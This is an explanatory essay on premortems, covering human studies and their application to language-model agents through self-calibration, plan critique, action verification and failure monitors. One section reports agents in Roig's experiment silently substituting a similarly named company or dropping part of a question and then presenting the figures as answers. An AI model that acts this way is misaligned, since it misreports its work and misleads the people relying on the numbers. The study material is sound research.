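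Records from real projects give a sense of what a premortem misses. EFCOG collected figures from 39 premortems at Savannah River, in which teams identified 1,232 risks, about 32 per session. It concluded that the method finds risks far more efficiently than others, but it had no comparison group. On projects that later compiled a full risk register, 313 of the 425 entries came from the premortem. The teams found the other 112 later, when they went through the project one activity at a time with checklists.

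The 74 per cent figure overstates how well the premortem works, because it came first and had the first chance to find the obvious risks. The 112 risks found later included about the same proportion of major ones, which a team that stopped after the premortem would have missed. The later reviewers were better informed, and EFCOG suggests that both this and the checklists helped. A premortem relies on what comes to mind, so a checklist can add risks that people didn't think of.

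### Whether anything changes afterwards

A list of risks is useful only if the team acts on it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) who did a premortem near the start of a year-long project to make a computer game. On average, the teams came up with 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. One of the main reasons they gave was that their game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines. Yet few teams revised their plans to simplify the game, which surprised the researchers.

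Perhaps the teams found it easier to add a safeguard than to give up part of a design they liked. Klein's steps end with a revised plan, but the method doesn't make people choose a revision that addresses the problems they listed. In the migration, this would be like writing "we may have missed a program that uses the old table" and then adding a line to the plan telling everyone to be careful.

The largest study is also the least favourable. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people online:

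| Task | People | Paid according to results |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting results in fantasy football | 708 | Yes |
| Reaching a personal health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Depending on their group, they then imagined doing badly, doing well, or getting an outcome that the researchers left open, and gave at least two reasons for it. Some groups skipped this exercise. Afterwards, participants could try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

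As in the smaller studies, imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure put more of the blame on causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. The researchers found no difference between the groups in whether people took action to improve their results.

Someone who blames bad luck for an imagined failure has little reason to change the plan. In the migration, "the network went down during the copy" would be bad luck, while "nobody searched for other programs that use the table" points to a step to add to the plan. Both explanations could be true, but a premortem that mainly produces the first kind will worry people without preparing them better.

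Defenders of the method can fairly object that these people were alone at a screen, with no colleagues to hear from and no project manager responsible for changing the plan. Outside causes also decide many basketball games, so naming them isn't always an excuse. This second point is weaker for the health goals, which depend much more on what people do themselves. If the objection about being alone is right, the benefit comes from the team and what it does with the list, and imagining a failure isn't enough.

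There is some evidence that teams act after a premortem. Dickinson describes a 2017 study of 187 undergraduates in six classes. Premortems helped team members see one another's point of view throughout the semester, and teams took steps to improve their results, though this doesn't show that their results improved.

The best evidence that premortems improve results comes from a field exercise reported in *Premortem light* (2016). In small teams, 48 students in a military officer training programme worked on six unfamiliar physical challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, fixated less on one approach and made significantly fewer errors, without taking longer overall.

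Each team was compared with itself, so the result can't come from one group having stronger cadets. But the premortem was compared with whatever the teams normally did, and any new and more structured check might have improved on that. The challenges were also short, and cadets usually find out about an error on one of them at once, while someone who overlooks the refund program doesn't find out until the end of the month.

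A trial that followed longer projects would help, and one may exist. Gandhi's (2023) CV, dated October, lists what appears to be the same research under a new title, with a final field experiment still in progress. In a talk that year, she called the premortem "popular yet untested". No results from the field experiment seem to have appeared since.

On current evidence, a manager can expect a premortem to lower the team's confidence and lengthen its list of reasons. The two experiments with professionals offer some evidence that the reasons will also be better. One small study of cadets is not enough to promise that a project will go better. The sensible way to judge a session is therefore to compare the plan before and after it. If the clerk's note about missing refunds is on the whiteboard but the plan still deletes the old table before anyone has moved the refund program, the session has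 not fixed the refund problem.

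## Running a premortem with a language-model agent

In a premortem, permission to criticise helps people who worry about annoying a manager, and silent writing keeps talkative colleagues from drowning others out. An agent working alone has neither problem, so these features seem to have little to offer it. If a premortem helps an agent, it more likely does so by directing its attention to failure or by telling it that the failure has already happened. Several research groups have told agents to look for faults, but tests in which agents are told that the plan has already failed are harder to find, so most of the evidence applies to the premortem only indirectly.

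### What a model can't bring to the meeting

Klein argued in 2025 that a language model can list a plan's risks but can't provide what a team gains from running a premortem together. The software team in Klein's 2007 article fits this view. A model reading the project plan might have listed "too slow on field laptops" among twenty other risks, but it could not have known that a colleague already had a faster algorithm.

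This is a good argument against replacing a team's premortem with a model's list. It is weaker when an agent works alone, since there is no meeting to replace. But the agent still lacks what a team would know, such as the finance clerk's knowledge of the monthly refunds. Before looking for faults, the agent could fill some of this gap by asking the finance office which payments and reports depend on customer records.

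In an early study at Michigan Technological University, Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, qualitatively compared students' responses to a plan with an evaluation of the same plan by OpenAI's GPT-4. They described this as a first step. Even a close match would not have shown that the reasons were right, because students and models can overlook the same things. Models have changed so much since then that the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

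An agent might also favour its own plan, much as people do. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having two models judge their own code and each other's, with 25 cases in each comparison. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own solutions a 74 per cent chance of success and Gemini 3 Pro's 51 per cent, while Gemini gave its own solutions 72 per cent and GPT's 91 per cent. The researchers interpret this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini, but a simpler explanation is that both models preferred GPT's solutions, which did succeed more often in the full experiment. Both models were overconfident about each other's code as well as their own, so favouritism can't be the main reason agents overrate their work.

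### How agents judged their own code

The 100 tasks in the full experiment came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all of them. A second agent on the same model estimated the chance of success under four conditions:

- Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything.
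- During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished solution.
- In another review after the work, it had to look for bugs, gaps and unusual cases before giving its estimate.

After an ordinary review, the average estimates of success ranged from 61 to 77 per cent, but the models had solved only 22 to 35 per cent of the tasks. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate and how well the estimates separated good solutions from bad ones.

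| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Excess confidence before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Excess confidence after ordinary review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Excess confidence after bug hunt | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
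| AUROC after bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before any code existed than after reading the finished solution, although the differences were small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code raises the reviewer's confidence. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success beforehand was 45 per cent, with a warning that the work depended on the exact name of an internal setting, which would be hard to find without an outside reference. After reading the code, the reviewer judged that the logic seemed sound and gave an estimate of 82 per cent, but the code failed.

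This is mildly encouraging for the premortem, which also takes place before any work is finished. But an AUROC of 0.64 is still poor, and Gemini's estimates beforehand averaged 99 per cent, which left almost no room to distinguish between tasks.

The estimates made during the work show that doubt alone isn't a useful warning. Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT's average estimate fell from 67 to 47 per cent, Gemini's from 87 to 67, and Claude's from 58 to 17, which was below its actual success rate. Confidence fell in 71 per cent of GPT's runs and 97 per cent of Claude's. It fell whether or not the work was succeeding, and at each checkpoint the averages for successful and failed runs were within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. A harness that stopped Claude whenever its confidence dropped sharply would therefore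 have been at least as likely to stop a successful run as a failed one.

### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to find bugs improved calibration for all three models. For failed solutions, the share of estimates that gave a 70 per cent or higher chance of success fell from 72 per cent after an ordinary review to 45 per cent after a review that looked for bugs.

Lowering every estimate equally would also have improved calibration, so Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the bug hunt lowered the estimates for solutions that worked and for solutions that failed:

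| Average fall in the estimate | Solutions that worked | Solutions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the bug hunt lowered the reviewer's estimates for good and bad work alike. A standard statistical correction to the ordinary reviewer's estimates reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug hunt reduced it only to 0.30. The correction needs a record of past results but no second review. For Gemini and Claude, the bug hunt seemed to separate good work from bad, but there were so few successful solutions that neither difference was statistically significant.

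In a case from Open Library, an online book catalogue, a bug hunt caught an error that the ordinary reviewer missed. The agent had to make a missing book identifier appear in search results, so it added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave this short, tidy change an 85 per cent chance of working. The bug hunter followed the data further and found that a later function would drop the identifier before anyone saw it. It gave the change 25 per cent, and the change failed. In another case, a bug hunter mentioned minor concerns but still gave 85 per cent to a solution that failed.

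This is an imperfect test of the premortem. The reviewers examined finished code, where the fault is often visible, but the fault in a plan may lie in something the plan never mentions. The prompt also asked for bugs without declaring that the code had failed, so a reviewer could find little and approve it. A premortem rules that out by telling people that the plan has failed. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the GPT result is a reason to repeat the comparison on the model a designer intends to use.

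### Declaring the outcome

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) told models that an outcome had happened, although they were testing forecasts of public events, not an agent's plans. They gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024, and compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability.

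The premortem prompt first asked the model to imagine that a year had passed and the event had definitely occurred, and to explain what led to it. It then asked the model to imagine that the event had definitely not occurred, and to explain what prevented it. The model gave its forecast only after both explanations.

The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. In the main analysis, the premortem prompt improved the score by 0.008, which could easily be chance. In a simpler analysis, the improvement was 0.013, but this was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had tested. In a second study with six models, they combined the premortem with another prompt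 about imagining different scenarios. In the main analysis, the combination did very slightly worse than the plain request, but this difference could also be chance.

The test had weaknesses. Explaining both outcomes may cancel any effect of explaining failure alone. Some questions were about events a week away, which fits badly with a story set a year later. The models, all now old, answered in one go without looking anything up. Still, the results give no reason to expect much from the declaration alone. The prompts that helped most in the simpler analysis asked how often similar events had happened before, but their effect was also not statistically significant in the main analysis.

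### Criticising a plan before it runs

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, tested criticism at the same point as a premortem, after the agent has written a plan but before it acts. Their reviewer works from a short list of mistakes that agents had made in earlier runs. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers ran an ordinary agent three times on each of 100 research questions. They kept the 32 questions on which it had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.
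2. A language model compared the good and bad runs and wrote 68 diagnoses of faulty planning. It merged these into four types of error, and the researchers dropped one type that they considered too narrow.
3. When the agent plans a new task, a second agent built on the same model reads the plan, the available tools and a summary of any work so far. It passes or fails the plan. To fail it, the reviewer has to name an error from the list, quote the faulty part and explain how it would affect the task.
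4. If the plan fails, the reviewer rewrites it with the help of examples from runs that made or avoided the same error.
5. If the agent gets stuck while working, it can ask for a new plan, which goes through the same review.

The three errors on the final list are accepting an answer without checking it against every condition in the task, relying on search summaries or general pages without checking the details, and continuing to use a tool that keeps failing.

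The main test was GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reading files. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 165 questions:

| Method | Questions answered correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 76 | 46% |
| Reflexion or Self-Refine, which review past attempts or answers | 82 each | 50% |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 83 | 50% |
| PreFlect without new plans during the work | 85 | 52% |
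| Full PreFlect | 96 | 58% |

PreFlect raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 to 59 per cent. The improvement was fairly cheap, as running GPT-4.1 on the whole set cost $54 with PreFlect and $46 without it.

Without the list of errors, the method did about as well as reviewing work afterwards, which suggests that an agent criticises a plan better when it knows how similar plans have failed. Replanning mattered about as much as the list. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from criticising plans, because no version kept the replanning and left out the criticism. GAIA also consists of questions to answer, so a bad plan wastes time but rarely destroys anything. For the migration, a firm would need its own list of errors from past database work, because most of the list above wouldn't apply.

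### A reason for every plan

The main danger of running a premortem with an agent is that a model told that a plan failed will find reasons even if the plan is good, because the instruction leaves no room to answer that nothing was wrong. People can invent reasons too, but a team usually discusses them before changing anything. An agent may revise the plan as soon as it has listed the reasons, which can make a sound plan worse.

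PreFlect's reviewer found critical errors in 74 per cent of the plans it read. It could pass a plan, and its prompt instructed it to report only errors that would cause failure. Wang, Cao and colleagues take the high rate as evidence that most plans were flawed, but they don't report how many of the rejected plans would have worked. Some probably would have, because the ordinary agent answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because one hard question can produce several plans.

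One way to limit false alarms is to train the critic to give warnings only when they are needed. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a separate model on an agent's past runs. Before each action, this model either lets the agent continue or describes the trouble ahead and how to avoid it. With these warnings, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 55 to 79 per cent in a text game of science tasks and from 73 to 80 per cent on a set of web tasks.

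More objections did not reliably improve results. In an earlier trial on the web tasks, the researchers gave the agent a forecast of the whole remaining run before every action. The agent revised its decisions more often than with shorter forecasts, and its success rate fell slightly below that of an agent with no forecasts. They also varied how readily the trained critic gave warnings in the science game. Success was highest, at 72 per cent, when the critic warned at about a quarter of the steps, compared with 70 per cent when it warned at nearly half and 67 per cent when it hardly ever warned. These differences are small, and training the critic required runs on about 700 tasks in one environment, which few firms could supply for a one-off migration.

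A firm without such records can have the agent test each reason before acting on it. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes BlackSwan, a method based on this idea. Whenever the agent proposes a command that would change something, the harness holds the command. The agent writes what the command should achieve, then lists specific ways it could be wrong, each tied to a particular part of the command. After that, it looks for evidence using read-only commands. It must confirm each suspicion, dismiss it, or mark it as impossible to settle yet. If it confirms any, it must write a different command.

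One example is an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message. The agent won't find that message by looking for evidence that its plan is right, but it might by asking how the guest list could be wrong.

The researchers tested BlackSwan on 417 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. With the open model Qwen3.5-27B and its thinking mode off, success rose from 48 per cent for an ordinary agent to about 82 per cent. They also separated the effect of asking for faults from the effect of writing them down first:

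| Tasks completed | Written down before checking | Formed while checking |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking the agent for faults made almost no difference when it thought of them as it went along, but added 5.6 points when it had to commit to a list first. Oh and colleagues explain that a model raising and checking doubts at the same time tends to choose doubts it expects to settle easily. So writing the list first may matter for an agent after all, because it keeps the agent from choosing doubts by how easy the evidence is to find. In a meeting, people write first for a different reason, to keep the loudest person from swaying their ideas.

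A high rate of objections isn't always a bad sign. BlackSwan rejected 54 per cent of the actions it checked, but its objections to the last action, when the agent declares a task finished, were concentrated in the tasks that failed. BlackSwan objected at that point in 21 per cent of failed tasks and 3 per cent of successful ones. A rival method that approves actions unless it finds a violation objected in 2 per cent of failed tasks and 4 per cent of successful ones. The extra checking made BlackSwan between 1.5 and 9.4 times as expensive as an ordinary agent on three of the four models tested.

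One of BlackSwan's rules is unsafe for a database migration. It lets a command run if the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion, on the grounds that only running the command would settle it. If a suspicion is still unresolved before an irreversible deletion, the harness should hold the command until a person decides.

### A prompt for the customer table

Suppose the agent has added a line to its migration plan, "Back up the old table", just before step 4 deletes that table. A premortem prompt could read:

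> It is six weeks from now, and the customer-table migration has failed badly. Every command finished without an error, but the firm has lost customer data or missed payments it owed. Before looking anything up, write down up to five causes. For each, name the line of the plan where the trouble began and a fact that would confirm the cause or rule it out. Then check each fact, using only tests on a disposable copy or read-only commands. Change the plan only where a check confirms a cause. If you can't settle one, hold step 4 and ask the database administrator. If you rule out every cause, report that you found no fault and leave the plan as it is.

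Six weeks is long enough to include the next monthly refund run. Saying that every command finished normally steers the agent away from crashes, which it would notice anyway, and towards failures that stay hidden at first. The last sentence lets the agent end the exercise without inventing a fault.

An agent might give these two reasons, among others:

| Reason | Line of the plan | Check | What follows |
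|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had tested the backup. The file was incomplete, so the firm couldn't recover the old table. | The backup before step 4 | Restore the backup to a disposable database and compare every record with the old table. | If records are missing, make a new backup and test it before step 4. |
| An unexpected technical problem corrupted the data. | None | None | Nothing, so the agent discards it. |

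The reason about the backup is useful even if the backup is fine, because the agent can check the backup in a few minutes and the result determines whether step 4 is safe. The reason about a technical problem might be true, but it gives the agent nothing to check or change. A quick way to spot such reasons is to ask whether they would also explain the failure of a completely different plan, as "an unexpected technical problem" would explain a failed office move.

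A tested backup would let the firm restore the old table when the refunds stop, but it wouldn't prevent the interruption. To prevent it, the agent also has to suspect that another program reads the old table. This problem is common enough in migrations that a model can think of it without knowing the firm.

Nobody yet knows whether telling the agent that the plan has already failed improves this prompt. A designer can test this by replacing the first paragraph with "List ways in which this plan could lose data or stop payments without an error message", keeping the rest of the prompt and the step limit unchanged, and running both versions on a mix of sound and faulty plans. If the statement that the plan has failed makes the agent delay more sound plans without catching more faulty ones, the version without it is better.

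## Noticing that the situation is new

A premortem draws on what the planner already knows about how such plans fail, so it helps less when a familiar action has an unfamiliar effect. Suppose the firm moving its customer records always deletes database tables with an in-house command, which empties a table one record at a time before removing it. The database also deletes a customer's invoices whenever that customer's record is deleted. The agent's training probably includes many migrations in which deleting an old table left the other tables unchanged. Step 4 looks normal, but at this firm it would erase the invoices.

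Human experts make the same kind of mistake. They can take a new situation for a familiar one, run a simulation that leaves out the factor that now matters, and then explain away the signs that something is wrong.

### Experts under changed rules

Pretz, Naples and Sternberg describe a study from the late 1980s in which Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play bridge against a computer with changed rules. When only a surface rule changed, the experts played much better than the novices. When a deeper change altered who leads the next trick (plays the first card of the next round), the experts' play deteriorated more than the novices' did, at least in the short run. In ordinary bridge, the winner of one trick leads the next. An expert who plans several tricks ahead probably relies on that rule at every step, and so has more to unlearn than a novice who plans one card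 at a time.

Later writers have made the result sound stronger. Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, writes that experts suffered more than novices from any rule change. The first account is safer because Sternberg, who ran the experiment, helped to write it. Although the experts lost more of their skill, they had started with more, and *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that they still beat the novices at the altered game.

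*Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* summarises three experiments that found a larger reversal. Researchers introduced new tax rules to experienced tax practitioners and to students. The practitioners' old knowledge interfered with their reasoning and their performance fell, while the students learned quickly and improved.

Paul Feltovich and colleagues concluded in 2006 that high proficiency in one field brings little advantage in others, even when the fields seem very similar. Kilov quotes them and adds an example from sport. Professional baseball hitters, who routinely hit balls travelling at over 153 kilometres an hour, could not hit pitches from the Olympic softball champion Jenny Finch. Her ball was larger and slower, at about 110 kilometres an hour, so it looked easier to hit, but she threw it differently and the field was different. A person or an agent therefore can't judge how far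 to trust its experience by how hard a task looks.

Bilalić and colleagues object that such studies don't test experts, because a game with changed rules is a new game and nobody is an expert in it yet. This is a fair defence of bridge experts, who presumably knew that the rules had changed. It reassures the firm less, because its agent doesn't know that its situation is new.

### Chess players who stopped at a good move

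To test experts in their own field, Bilalić and colleagues gave chess players a position with two ways to win. One took five moves and used "smothered mate", a famous pattern that young players learn. The other was less familiar and took three. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit.

Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. How often they found it depended heavily on their level. The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them to guess how players would do:

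| Level | Found the shorter win | Other experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not asked |
| International masters | 50% | 86% |
| Masters | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 59% |

When one piece was moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the shorter win found it. Seeing a good solution had kept them from seeing a better one. A comparison with weaker players, who saw only the version without the smothered mate, showed that the familiar pattern had reduced the experts to about the level of players three standard deviations below them. Players that much weaker would normally have no chance of beating them.

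The players had no way of noticing the problem, because their first answer did win. They looked for a shorter win for only about eight or nine seconds before giving up. The predictions suggest that experts also underestimate how strongly a familiar pattern holds other experts' attention, so a colleague's claim that "any professional would spot that" is weak evidence that a professional will.

The grandmasters' success is the main evidence that rigidity doesn't simply grow with skill. They found the shorter win after a median of 7 seconds, while the players who missed it spent 8 or 9 seconds looking. Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest players remember the rarer pattern well enough for it to come to mind in those few seconds. In a second experiment with different positions and players, stronger players were again more likely to find the best move. But the grandmasters' perfect score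 in the first experiment may overstate their ability. The researchers fitted a statistical model to all the players' results in that experiment, and it gave an average grandmaster a 64 per cent chance of finding the shorter win.

So the best experts adapt better partly because fewer situations are new to them. If language models are similar, further training should help them with unusual database settings that appear somewhere in their training data, but it can't teach them a rule that exists only inside one firm.

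Dane, in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, argues that rigidity also depends on a person's surroundings and on where they direct their attention, and that experts can overcome it. Designers can rarely retrain a model but can change what it looks at, so this account is more useful to them. Pretz and colleagues cite a finding that experts spend more time than novices working out what kind of problem they have, and then solve it faster.

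### The valve at Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania involved a false match, a missing factor and explained-away signs, all in one morning. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, describes it in detail.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. Pressure had risen in the cooling system, so a relief valve opened to release some of it. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.

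A light in the control room went off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off. The valve was still open, but the operators were now mentally simulating a plant in which it was closed.

Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system. The operators judged how much water the whole system contained by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds some steam as a cushion, and that level was rising fast. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They falsely matched what they saw to a system with too much water, and within a few minutes they cut the emergency flow sharply. With a leak at the top of the pressurizer, the tank could fill while the reactor below it was running short of water, but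 the operators' model of the plant did not include this possibility.

Several signs could have shown them the mistake:

| Sign | How the operators explained it | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe beyond the relief valve stayed hot | The valve had leaked slightly for some time, and it had only just opened | Hot water was still escaping |
| The water level rose while the pressure fell | They acted on the level | The system was losing water through a leak |
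| Water collected in the reactor building | They did not connect it with the valve | The escaping water had overflowed its tank |

The second sign was probably the best one. If the emergency pumps had been overfilling a closed system, its pressure should have gone up. The commission thought the operators should have recognized from the falling pressure and steady coolant temperature that they were losing coolant.

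The hot pipe shows how people explain away a violated expectancy. The plant's emergency procedure listed a temperature above 200 degrees Fahrenheit (93 °C) as a sign of an open valve, and the reading reached 285. The shift supervisor told the commission that he had expected the pipe to be hot, since the valve had just opened, and to take some time to cool. That was reasonable at five past four. But he set no limit on "some time", so no later reading could contradict his explanation. If he had written down "below 200 degrees by half past four", the same thermometer would have revealed the open valve almost two hours before anyone closed off the leak.

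The valve let water out for two hours and 22 minutes. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the backup valve behind it. By then much of the reactor's core was no longer covered by water, and part of it melted.

The operators' response was understandable, since more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and they were following what they had learned. The situation also wasn't new to everyone. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency water when the level rose. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned in a memo about what could happen at full power, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Likewise, an administrator at the firm with the customer table may know about the linked invoices, in which case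 the situation would be new only to the agent.

### Training people to question their own reading

In the 1993 volume by Klein and colleagues, Marvin Cohen argued that decision aids should support better versions of the strategies people already prefer. He later applied this idea to recognition. In *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (1996), Cohen, Jared Freeman and Steve Wolf proposed that skilled decision makers first recognise a situation and then, if they have time, criticise their own reading of it by looking for missing information, conflicting evidence and assumptions that may be unreliable.

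Cohen and his colleagues turned this into training for naval officers, who often have to decide whether an approaching ship or aircraft is hostile. The training has four steps:

1. The officer builds a story around the current reading. If this aircraft means to attack, what should it have done already, and what should it do next?
2. The officer compares the story with the facts, and explains any that don't fit.
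3. The officer looks at all these explanations together and asks whether the story now needs too many of them. If it does, the officer tries to build a different one.
4. The officer plans for the possibility that the favoured story is wrong.

In the first step the officer forms expectancies, and in the third the officer keeps count of how many have been explained away. The training also uses the same imaginary crystal ball as the premortem. An instructor tells the officer that the officer's reading of the situation is definitely wrong, and the officer has to explain how the facts could still be as they are. Before starting, officers ask whether there is time, whether a mistake would be serious, and whether anything about the case is unfamiliar. If any answer is no, they act at once.

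In two experiments, the training led naval officers to notice more conflicting evidence and think of more alternative explanations in simulated encounters. This is encouraging, because an expert fixated on one explanation fails to do these things. But the training had taught the officers to produce conflicts and alternatives, so the increases partly show that they followed the lesson. The increases are weaker evidence that the officers would identify a real aircraft correctly.

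The simpler remedy is to write down specific expectancies beforehand, but nobody seems to have tested this against a fair control in this kind of work. The argument for it rests mainly on cases like the hot pipe. It takes little effort, however, and it would suit an agent better than it suits an officer under attack, since an agent already works in writing.

### Agents that guess instead of looking

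Agents also act on assumptions about what a system is usually like. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read through 900 runs by IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model had 30 runs at each of ten office tasks, such as creating files, analysing spreadsheets and querying a database.

In the database tasks, the agent had to find which tables held the answer and write a query. One of its tools displays the structure of the whole database, but Granite usually didn't start with it. It guessed that there was a table named "orders" and sent a query, which failed because the firm's table was named "enterprise_orders". In its successful runs, it then listed the tables and corrected itself. In other runs, it found the right table but kept guessing column names, or avoided the difficulty by dropping part of the question, for example by counting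 orders from every region instead of the one the task named.

| Runs answered correctly, out of 30 | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Six questions | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| One question, more irrelevant tables | 19 | 19 | 20 |

A wrong table name does little harm, because the database returns an error. Wrong guesses about what the data mean are false matches, and they are worse because the agent gets a number instead of an error. Some agents took "South" to include the Southeast and Southwest, which this firm counted as separate regions. Others filtered by a region code that didn't exist and reported the result, zero, without checking it. In the task with extra tables, all ten of DeepSeek's failures came from multiplying each order's amount by a product's price, although the amount was already the revenue.

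The most troubling pattern appeared when the database had no data for a company in the question, so the correct answer was zero. DeepSeek and Llama sometimes established that the company wasn't there, then chose another with a similar name and reported its figures. In other runs, DeepSeek dropped the company from the query and counted everyone. Roig suspects that training models to be helpful causes this. Whatever the cause, the agents had noticed that an expectancy was violated, and they changed the question to fit the data.

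Short instructions helped considerably. When instructed to start with the tool that displays the database's structure, Granite answered the single question correctly in all 30 runs, up from 13. For DeepSeek, an instruction to look at the structure first and to answer zero for a missing company raised success on the six questions from 53 to 88 per cent. Part of DeepSeek's gain came because the instruction supplied one of the answers. Most of its remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the instruction hadn't mentioned. DeepSeek had apparently learned how to handle missing companies, but not that other missing items need the same care.

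All three models ran without extended reasoning, and newer models now outperform them, so a current agent may well guess less. The instruction to look first is still worth keeping because it adds little work.

### What happens when a familiar task changes

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) tested models on difficult competition problems, each altered slightly so that the usual method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some of this drop may be because the new problems were harder. But the paper also found models applying the original method without checking whether it still fitted, much as a chess player goes for the smothered mate. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the size of the drop is out of date.

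An accident in Roig's experiment in effect tested how agents handle changed rules. The server allowed only one tool at a time, but a faulty update had removed this rule from the instructions. Llama had a strong tendency to use several tools at once, so it repeatedly broke the rule. Each time, the server returned a message explaining the rule, and Llama usually adapted at once or within another two attempts. It then completed the simple file tasks in 59 of 60 runs.

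The same model did badly when nothing indicated that its usual approach didn't fit the system, as with the region codes. This fits the kitchen experiment, in which feedback removed the mistakes that caused an error message but left the latent ones. An agent may adapt quite well to a new rule once the environment returns an error, but the delete command in the example never returns one.

Agents can catch an error on their own if the result is absurd enough. In one spreadsheet task, Llama often assumed a column was named "age" when its name was "AGE_YRS". Its code hid the error and reported an average customer age of zero. Llama read the result, recognized that it couldn't be right, and looked up the real name. It recovered from an error of this kind in 21 of its 22 successful runs. No one had asked it to write down an expectancy, but it had one from common knowledge about customers' ages.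 It would not have noticed a plausible wrong answer, such as an average age of 41 taken from the wrong column.

### Monitors that warn while the agent works

Another approach is to let a separate program watch the agent. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained such a monitor on the records of earlier runs, each marked only as a success or a failure. It works in four stages:

1. Ordinary code turns each step into a short record of the action, the tool, its result and whether it worked.
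2. The monitor sorts each record into one of 16 or 32 types of event, which it learned during training.
3. A small neural network keeps a running summary of these events and updates the estimated risk of failure after every step.
4. If the risk passes a set limit, the monitor gives a warning.

In one case, an agent was helping a customer whose phone couldn't send picture messages. It repeated the same repairs and never changed the phone's network setting. The monitor warned at step 13 of 20, which left time for someone to step in.

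The researchers tested the monitor on four sets of tasks, covering websites, customer service, command-line work and general skills. They set the limit so that about 10 per cent of successful runs would cause a false alarm. The monitor caught between 56 and 93 per cent of the failed runs, depending on the set. Older methods also caught many failures, but mostly just before the run ended.

Even a good monitor of this kind would give mostly false warnings when the agent is reliable. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, a monitor with these rates would catch between 28 and 47 of them but also stop about 95 sound runs, so at least two thirds of its warnings would be false. That many false warnings may be acceptable before a deletion but not before every step. The monitor is still better than watching for a drop in the agent's own confidence, which fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones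 in tests by Kaddour and colleagues.

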